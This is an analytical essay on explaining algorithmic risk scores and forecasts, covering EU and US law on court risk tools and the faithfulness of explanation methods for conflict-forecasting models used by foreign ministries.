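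The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

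As a result, an official may see the formula while the person it scored does not. This is better than a flat refusal like the one Poland's justice ministry gave over PSORR, because the official could run the model and check whether the explanation is faithful, provided the authority has someone who can do that.

### Explanations of advice under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers advice more directly. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The law enforcement entry includes systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The justice entry includes systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The migration entry includes systems that assess the risk posed by someone who wants to enter a country, and systems that help officials examine asylum or visa applications. PSORR would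 probably count as high-risk, because the Act treats authorities that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement. It is less clear whether a short points score that staff add up by hand is an AI system.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises what the EU AI Act requires. Under Article 13 and the related Article 14, a system's developer must give instructions to the organisation that uses it, covering the system's purpose and limits, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it. Under Article 86, when an Annex III system supports a decision, the organisation must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

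Article 86 therefore does not require the decision to be solely automated. It also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which no attribution method can provide, because that role depends on what the judge did with the score. A chart of each feature's contribution to a score of 4 would not show, for example, that the judge set the score aside because the defendant had been in hospital.

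Not all of these duties are in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems listed in Annex III, and to Article 13.

Sovrano and colleagues also tried to measure how well explanation methods suit the Act. They rated ten methods, each cited by at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether the method lists only features that influence the output. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one. A lawyer on the team judged which properties each article requires. A method's final score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its ratings on the required properties.

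For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. Anchors, which explains a prediction by a short if-then rule, scored 0.68. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, scored 0.67, and LIME scored 0.40.

This ranking is less reliable than its decimal scores suggest. SHAP received full marks both for listing only influential features and for missing none. Yet it can assign a share to a feature that makes no difference to a defendant's score, and a share of zero to a feature that determines the score. If both ratings dropped from 5 to 3, SHAP's score would be 0.67 and Anchors would narrowly lead. The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 to see how much the ranking depends on them, but this does not test the ratings.

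DiCE lost most of its points for stability, because its search can return different counterfactuals on different runs. Anyone with a short published formula can work out the effect of a change without a search. The study does not cover such formulas, since it leaves out models that are readable by design. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not prove compliance with the Act.

### American courts: warnings and proof of reliability

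The best-known US ruling on a secret risk score required a warning rather than an explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant whose judge had a COMPAS report on file at sentencing argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula he could not see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must carry written cautions, including that the score's owner does not disclose how the factors are weighed.

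Being able to check the inputs is a limited safeguard. Glenn Rodríguez could prove that his COMPAS form contained an error, but not what effect the error had. A written caution would not have helped him either, because the judge would learn from it that the weights are unknown, but not which way they might be wrong.

A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would apply when a party offers a computer's output at trial in place of an expert's testimony. The output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The rules of evidence mostly do not apply to bail hearings and sentencing, so Rule 707 would not cover the usual uses of a risk score. It is still relevant because its drafters had to decide whether a court can trust a model that nobody can explain.

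The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, revised the text in May after public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, a court should usually find that a process that cannot be explained has not been shown to be reliable. A party could still overcome this problem by presenting an expert who describes how the model was trained, together with validation studies that show a low error rate.

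A well-tested opaque model could therefore pass while a readable model with poor results failed. The note suggests checking whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether the model was tested in similar circumstances. The PSA might have had difficulty passing these checks in Dane County. The focus on testing seems a sensible correction to the idea that openness is enough. But an error rate describes many cases at once and does not help a party show that the output is wrong in theirs. The draft partly addresses this by including a check on whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works.

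The rule may never take effect. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May not to seek a new round of comments yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. Invited experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software at a meeting in Boston on 15 October (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions or recommendations, which could include a points score in a spreadsheet. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley (2026) in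 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### A stricter standard for criminal courts

None of these laws requires a court to use a model that people can interpret directly. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* (XAI means explainable AI), argues that criminal courts should accept only such models. He divides the remaining, opaque models by whether they have adequate post-hoc explanations. He would ban those without adequate explanations from every court, because parties are owed reasons and a higher court has to be able to review them.

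Porębski would also ban opaque models that come with explanations from criminal courts. Criminal law has to protect people from the state as well as punish the guilty, and he thinks an approximate explanation adds a risk that the accused should not have to bear. He also makes the more technical argument that courts have to resolve remaining doubts in favour of the accused, and a tool that nobody fully understands creates more doubts. In an extreme case, he writes, flaws in the tool could lead to an acquittal.

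Civil courts mostly settle disputes about money and contracts, and they value speed more. Porębski's scheme implies that they could accept an opaque model with a good explanation. He compares this with online hearings, which Poland has widely allowed in civil trials since 2020 but restricts in criminal ones.

Porębski's argument about doubt works best for a tool that helps to decide guilt. A risk score for bail or early release does not prove that anyone committed a crime, so the rule about doubt does not apply to it in the same way. Whether a case is civil or criminal is also only a rough guide to what is at stake, since a civil court may decide who raises a child and a criminal court may impose a small fine. A standard based on the possible harm to the person would follow Porębski's reasoning more closely than one based on the type of court.

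One might argue that an approximate explanation of a model's advice is enough if a person makes the decision and gives reasons for it. Porębski concedes that nobody can trace the processes in a judge's brain, and that the reasons the judge declares are legally sufficient. Courts also take advice from doctors and probation officers who cannot fully explain their impressions.

This comparison leaves out cross-examination. A lawyer can ask a probation officer whether she would have written the same report without the pending charge, and follow up if the answer is vague. A SHAP chart gives the lawyer one set of numbers and no way to follow up. An opaque score would be much easier to justify as advice if the defence could rerun the model with changed entries, because the lawyer could test it almost like a witness. But where a readable model predicts about as well, as in the comparisons on reoffending,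 it is hard to see what a court gains by choosing the opaque one and arranging for reruns.

### Why the score is high, and why the judgment is right

A more basic objection applies to both readable models and post-hoc explanations. They describe what caused a score, but a judgment needs reasons that justify it in law, and a cause of the score may not be such a reason.

The PSA, for example, adds 2 points to the new-arrest score of anyone under 23. Youth helps predict new arrests, so the points may be accurate. But a judge who wrote "I am detaining him because he is 22" would not have given an acceptable reason, and in many legal systems youth counts in a defendant's favour. Conversely, a hospital stay excuses a missed court date, but the model may not include it.

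A legal reason must also connect the facts to a legal test, such as whether the defendant would return to court under a condition milder than detention. Even a court that fully understands a risk estimate of 0.40 cannot tell from it whether a milder condition would be enough, and the formula does not specify how much risk the law requires for detention.

Judges still need to know what caused the score, if only to avoid counting a fact twice. A judge who reads in the file that the defendant missed a court date, and then sees a score that is high for the same reason, may take the score as separate confirmation. A judge who knows the formula can see that the score adds little. The judge can also check for factors that the law forbids, and a readable model is better for this because it lists every factor, including those that did not affect this defendant's score.

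A rough test of whether a score was only advice is to read the written judgment without it. If the remaining reasons still support the result, the judge has given the defendant reasons to challenge on appeal. If they do not, the judge has drawn strongly on the score, and a court that followed the SCHUFA ruling might treat the score itself as the decision.

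## Forecasting models in foreign ministries and peace work

Foreign ministries and aid agencies use models to forecast where fighting will start or get worse, and Germany's foreign ministry has helped to test one that forecasts votes at the United Nations. The models' builders explain these forecasts with surrogate models, feature attributions or readable rules. Such explanations can describe what a model does, but a ministry usually also wants to know how to change the outcome, which it can't learn from any explanation of the model.

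### What the models forecast

VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, is a joint project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, VIEWS forecasts the number of deaths in fighting that involves a government, and the chance of at least 25 such deaths, for every country and every month up to three years ahead. For 2026, PRIO (2025) reported forecasts of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month.

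Anyone can download the VIEWS forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual project report, names the British, German and Canadian governments among the users. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) mentions organisations that put such forecasts on the dashboards they consult when making decisions. According to *VIEWS-PIN*, however, VIEWS rarely learns what users do with the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a desk officer reads a forecast's explanation, only its number, or neither.

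The exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. PRIO is helping it design a protocol that would feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about early funding for food crises. The funding scheme had not started when PRIO wrote its report. If it starts, the forecasts will work more as a trigger for funding than as advice.

The vote forecasts come from SWP's *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). SWP, a German foreign policy institute, worked with the Federal Foreign Office on a model that predicts which states will change their vote when a contested resolution returns to the UN General Assembly. The researchers trained it on human rights resolutions, using each state's voting record, type of government, memberships, economy and diplomatic capacity.

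They illustrate it with a Russian resolution on cybercrime, which Germany and its allies opposed. An earlier version had passed in 2018 by 94 votes to 59. For the 2019 vote, the model flagged 37 states as likely to change position. The researchers struck out the United States, Canada and South Korea, because nobody who knew the dispute would have expected them to switch. The remaining list did this well:

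| | Changed its vote | Did not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the list | 21 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 19 | 140 |

A random list of 34 states would have contained about seven that changed, so the model did better than chance, but it still missed almost half of the changes. Its predictions were correct for 161 of the 193 states, and predicting no change for every state would have been correct for 153.

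SWP also reports that the model seemed to work differently for different countries and that the researchers had not found out why. Attributions might help explain this, for example by showing that the model relies on the regional group for some states and on the type of government for others. They might also help diplomats, who can already tell that the United States won't switch sides. But the list also included Benin and Samoa, and an embassy would want to know why the model had listed them before it approached either government. The published list gives only how each state had voted the year before.

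Visa triage, in which a model scores applicants so that officials know whom to check closely, differs from forecasting about states because it judges a person. SWP mentions consular affairs as an area where foreign ministries already use AI. If a consulate scores applicants, its position is much closer to a court's. Unlike a forecast about a state, a visa score involves a personal file that may contain errors and is subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

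### How VIEWS explains its forecasts

The VIEWS forecast combines the outputs of many models, most of them random forests or boosted trees. *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) describes how the team uses surrogate models to explain the forecast. Each surrogate is an additive model that predicts the forecasts for all countries from only one or two of the inputs.

A surrogate that uses only the number of deaths in the latest month of data accounts for about 91% of the variation in the forecasts six months ahead, and 87% three years ahead. A surrogate that uses infant mortality and a democracy score accounts for about 17%. In that second surrogate, forecast deaths rise with infant mortality and peak at a democracy score of 0.2, among partly democratic states.

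VIEWS publishes five surrogate models, which it describes on its page *What drives the VIEWS forecasts?* They cover conflict history, conflict in neighbouring countries, infant mortality, population and democracy. Each gives a number of deaths for each country and month. VIEWS warns that these numbers do not add up to the main forecast and that they are "statements about the model, not the real world".

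They overlap a lot. Slides by Hegre (2023), who leads the VIEWS team, show which features matter by giving six figures, one per input, including 0.877 for conflict history, 0.360 for neighbouring conflict and 0.212 for population. The figures sum to 2.19, so they can't be shares of a whole. Countries with violent pasts often have violent neighbours, and each surrogate's figure includes whatever its input has in common with the others. A reader used to SHAP charts could easily mistake the figures for a division of the forecast.

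The 91% is also less informative than it seems, because the conflict-history surrogate comes close to the forecast mainly by separating countries at war from countries at peace, which a ministry can do without a model. Every country with no deaths in the latest month has the same input, so the surrogate gives all of them the same forecast and can't explain why the full model ranks one peaceful country above another. Yet *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* argues that early warnings are most useful before large-scale violence breaks out in places that have seen little of it.

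The surrogate with democracy and infant mortality does distinguish between peaceful countries, but it may misstate what the full model uses. Like Rudin's surrogate that uses race, it could rely on an input that the full model does not use. The *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* contains a hint of this. When the researchers removed single models from an unweighted version of the ensemble, they found that most of those built only on democracy or development data had made its forecasts worse.

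The surrogates adequately summarize how the forecasts vary between countries, but someone who wants to know whether the democracy score affected the forecast for Guinea would need to change the score and run the model again. An outsider with enough computing skill could do this because PRIO publishes the code, whereas a defendant cannot do the same with COMPAS.

### The Italian ministry's attributions

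Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics*, describe an early-warning system they built with Italy's foreign ministry. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it forecasts deaths for the next twelve weeks in 168 countries. The researchers used data from ACLED, a project that records political violence and protests worldwide, to count the events of each type, such as armed clashes and air strikes, per country and week. Each forecast uses the previous 48 weeks of these counts.

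Macis and colleagues explain a forecast with integrated gradients, which requires a baseline case. They used average event counts as the baseline instead of the obvious choice, a week with no events, because they thought an absence of unrest might matter to a forecast. With a baseline of zero, an event type with no events can never receive a contribution, because the real case and the baseline don't differ on it.

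Suppose a model forecasts 10 deaths plus 2 for every armed clash, and the average is 15 clashes a week. The forecast is 10 for a country with no clashes and 40 for one with the average number. The first country's clash count therefore contributes −30 relative to the average baseline and nothing relative to the zero baseline. The average baseline helps explain why the country's forecast is below average, while the zero baseline shows how much the recorded events added to it.

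The contributions also depend on which country's average is used as the baseline. The paper's sample data show 155 armed clashes in Afghanistan in one week of 2016. A week with 100 clashes would be quiet by that standard but extremely violent by most other countries', so the same count could lower the forecast against one baseline and raise it against another. A chart for diplomats should state the average next to the contributions.

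The published charts also omit the direction of each contribution. For each country, the researchers took the absolute size of every contribution and rescaled it so that the largest equals 1. The charts therefore rank event types by the size of their effect, so an officer can see that air strikes mattered to a forecast, but not whether they raised or lowered it.

Macis and colleagues expected that policymakers would be unlikely to trust forecasts without detailed explanations, but they had not yet tested the rankings with policymakers. They planned surveys, interviews and sessions in which users would make decisions with the model's output. Like any test of reliance, these sessions would need to include some forecasts that are badly wrong. The researchers did not set out to compare the system's accuracy with that of other models. A ministry would need that comparison first, because explaining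 a poor forecast doesn't make it more accurate.

### Rough sets and the undecided cases

Readable rules avoid the need for a baseline or a surrogate. One way to derive them is with rough sets, which Zdzislaw Pawlak introduced in the early 1980s. The method sorts cases into those that the data can decide and those that it can't. Here is an invented table of eight countries:

| Country | Fighting last year | Food-price spike | Fighting this year |
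| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | no |
| F | no | yes | no |
| G | no | no | no |
| H | no | no | no |

The method first groups countries that have the same recorded features: A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H. It then forms two sets. The lower approximation contains the groups in which every country had fighting this year, here A and B. The upper approximation contains the groups in which at least one did, here A, B, C and D. The countries in the upper set but not the lower one, C and D, form the boundary region. Their recorded features can't determine whether they had fighting, because both have the same entries but only one of them did.

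The rules follow directly:

- If there was fighting last year and food prices have spiked, expect fighting.
- If there was fighting last year and food prices have not spiked, the outcome is undecided.
- If there was no fighting last year, expect none.

A logistic regression would give C and D a middling probability, and the reader couldn't tell whether it reflected conflicting cases or average ones. The rule list shows that the records conflict. An officer would then ask what set the two countries apart, which might be a peace agreement missing from the table.

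Writers on rough sets call the lower approximation "certain", but this means only that the table contains no exception. The first rule rests on two countries, and if each had had only an even chance of fighting, there would still have been fighting in both one time in four. Adding features makes this problem worse. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 profiles, more than five for every member of the UN, so most countries would be alone in their group. A group of one has no exceptions, so the boundary region would shrink towards nothing while the rules became worthless.

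Numbers such as trade volumes also have to be sorted into bands before the rough-set method can group cases. Crossingham (2008) tests the method on disputes between states in the dissertation *Using Optimisation Techniques to Granulise Rough Set Partitions*, using four bands and accepting that the lost detail reduces accuracy. *Rough sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011) found rough sets less accurate than a neuro-fuzzy model, which combines a neural network with graded rules, but the rough-set rules were easier to read.

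### Marwala's case for a pair of models

Tshilidzi Marwala, who supervised that dissertation, returns to the idea in *From Black Box to Watchtower* (May 2026), an article for the United Nations University. He argues that officials who act on a score they can't question have handed over their judgement, and that rough sets would give them rules to check and challenge. He calls the boundary region the model's "most important output" because it directs attention to the most volatile cases. He also proposes adding fuzzy logic, which replaces yes and no with degrees such as "moderate instability".

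However, he wants to keep the stronger opaque models. He thinks the best early-warning systems will be hybrids that use a high-performing model to identify risks and a readable one to explain them to decision-makers.

Whether that explanation is faithful depends on how the builder joins the two models, which Marwala leaves open. If the builder fits the rules to the opaque model's forecasts, the rules are a surrogate and, like the VIEWS surrogates, may use different inputs from the original and be wrong about some countries. If the builder fits the rules to past conflicts, independently of the opaque model, they produce a second forecast and do not explain the first. Even when the two forecasts agree, they may do so for different reasons.

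Suppose the opaque model is right in 90 of 100 yes/no forecasts and the rules in 85. Say they agree in 85 cases, of which 80 are right, and disagree in the other 15, where the opaque model is right 10 times and the rules 5 times. The opaque model's whole advantage comes from those 15 cases, but there the rules give the opposite forecast, so they can't explain the one the ministry is supposed to trust. They can offer an explanation only in the 85 cases where the rules alone would have given the same forecast.

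This holds for yes/no forecasts in general, because two models that agree on a case are either both right or both wrong. Two independent forecasts are still worth having, and a disagreement is a good reason to send the case to a country expert. But the screen should label the rules as a second opinion and show how often the two models disagree. Marwala's audit trail, in which officials trace a conclusion back to observable conditions, covers only the rules.

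Another option is to merge the two techniques, as *Neuro-rough sets for modeling interstate conflict* does with a neural network and rough sets. The paper claims that the combined model has the accuracy of the neural network and the transparency of rough sets. A reader can check by hand whether the rules shown produce the forecast, as with a points score. If they do, no separate surrogate model is needed to explain it.

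### How a ministry's needs differ from a court's

The GDPR gives a state no right to an explanation of a forecast, so any pressure for a faithful explanation has to come from inside the ministry or from its partners. A misleading explanation would therefore probably go unnoticed longer in a ministry than in a court, where a defendant has a strong motive to find the mistake.

Ministries also have far fewer events to learn from than a court with thousands of missed court dates on record. *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (Marwala and Lagazio, 2007) uses 27,737 records from 1946 to 1992, each covering one pair of states in one year. Only 892 of them, or 3%, contained a new military dispute. On test data, the better version of the book's neural network found 286 of 392 disputes, but it raised 7,137 alarms, of which only one in 25 was right.

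With so few events, it is hard to check a forecast and even harder to check a rule about a particular kind of country. Preventive action adds to the difficulty. SWP points out that police patrols sent to a predicted crime spot can deter the crime and so change the data used for later predictions. Similarly, if a ministry heeds a warning and mediates successfully, the warning will look like a false alarm in its records.

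Publishing the rule is also riskier when the model makes predictions about states. A defendant can't go back and attend a hearing he missed last year, and if he attends the next one to keep his score low, he is doing what the court wants. Governments can manipulate a rule's inputs more easily. SWP notes that states sometimes gain from sending misleading signals in negotiations. It also suggests that analysts could scan official statements for clues, and counts 115 mentions of "Council of Europe" in a UN report on cybercrime, where a friendly mention was a hint of reluctance to back Russia. If a published rule gave weight to that phrase, a diplomat could easily add it to a speech.

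The misleading signals are documented, but the idea that states would exploit a published model is an inference. The risk depends on the model's inputs. Recent deaths, which closely track the VIEWS forecasts, are much harder to fake than a speech, although a government can hide them by keeping reporters away from a battlefield. VIEWS publishes its forecasts and code despite the risk. A ministry could share the rule with its own staff and allies but keep it from the states it forecasts.

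An explanation in a ministry also has to persuade people who never saw the model, because the desk officer has to convince a superior, who may have to convince a partner government. Institutions seem to want explanations. Canada's defence department and armed forces launched a forecasting contest in 2024 and asked teams for machine-generated explanations along with their forecasts of conflict deaths. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, presents a model whose forecasts users can trace to similar past episodes, and calls this an important advantage for convincing decision-makers.

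It is probably an advantage, but an explanation can convince a minister without reflecting what the model computed. Schincariol's approach partly guards against this because its forecast comes from past episodes, and an expert can dispute whether they resemble the present one. A chart of contributions gives the expert less to dispute. Sharing explanations with allies may also be difficult, although this can only be inferred here. If an important input is secret, the officer must either omit it, which makes the explanation unfaithful, or withhold the explanation.

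### A predictor is not a lever

After forecasting disputes, Marwala and Lagazio turned to what they called controlling them. They treated four inputs as controllable: democracy, alliances, relative strength and the two states' dependence on trade with each other. They searched for changes to these inputs that would turn the network's output from conflict to peace. They report that changing trade dependence alone "avoids all the predicted conflicts", and so does changing relative strength alone.

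The search shows what would change the network's output, but not whether more trade would keep two hostile states at peace, since their hostility may be the reason they trade little. Relative strength is also an odd variable to try to change, since the paper measures it by factors such as population, steel production and military spending, and elsewhere describes national power as hard for policy to influence. Ten years later, *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) still presented the method as a way to "produce a peaceful outcome".

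Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, measured how much an input's importance to a forecast can differ from its causal effect. They trained boosted trees to forecast food crises from monthly district data from 80 countries, and used SHAP to rank the inputs. Separately, they estimated how much a sudden worsening of each input, compared with the district's usual level, raises the chance of a crisis three months later.

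| Input | Importance in the forecasts (SHAP) | Estimated effect on the chance of a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local food-price level | Highest of all | None detectable |
| INFORM Risk Index, a rating of crisis risk | Second highest | Could not be estimated |
| Number of displaced people | Highest among the conflict inputs | Could not be estimated |
| Recent conflict events | Lowest | +1.7 or +4.9 percentage points, depending on the source of the event data |

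An official who read the SHAP ranking as a list of causes would put food prices first and conflict last. The estimated effects suggest nearly the reverse, although sudden spikes in food prices, as distinct from their level, did raise the risk by about 1 point. For rainfall and other farming conditions, SHAP importance and estimated effect agreed. Machefer and colleagues could not estimate an effect for displacement, because they had only national figures, or for the risk index, because it hardly changes within a district. That stability can also make a rating an excellent predictor, since it identifies the places where crises keep happening.

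Their estimates of effects come from records rather than experiments, so they could be wrong if something unrecorded drives both the shock and the crisis. They are still a better guide to policy than SHAP values, which aren't designed to measure effects in the world. Iacus and colleagues likewise describe the most informative inputs to their conflict network as relevant to prediction, without calling them causes. Ministries also can't influence every cause; for example, knowing that battles bring on food crises doesn't tell a diplomat how to stop a battle.

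Counterfactual explanations serve defendants well but are the riskiest kind in a ministry. A defendant who reads "Without the pending charge, your score would be 0.10" knows which entry to dispute, and correcting that entry changes the score. But a minister is likely to hear "With more trade between them, the forecast would be peace" as advice about trade. The officer who passes it on should at least say that the sentence describes the model, not the effect of more trade.

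SWP suggests that Germany and its allies should have concentrated on the states its vote-forecasting model flagged. But a state that is about to change its vote anyway may not need a visit, and one that looks settled might respond to a good offer. SWP says that machine learning can't uncover causes and that finding them takes a conventional scientific study. Such a study would compare similar states that diplomats did and did not lobby, over many votes.
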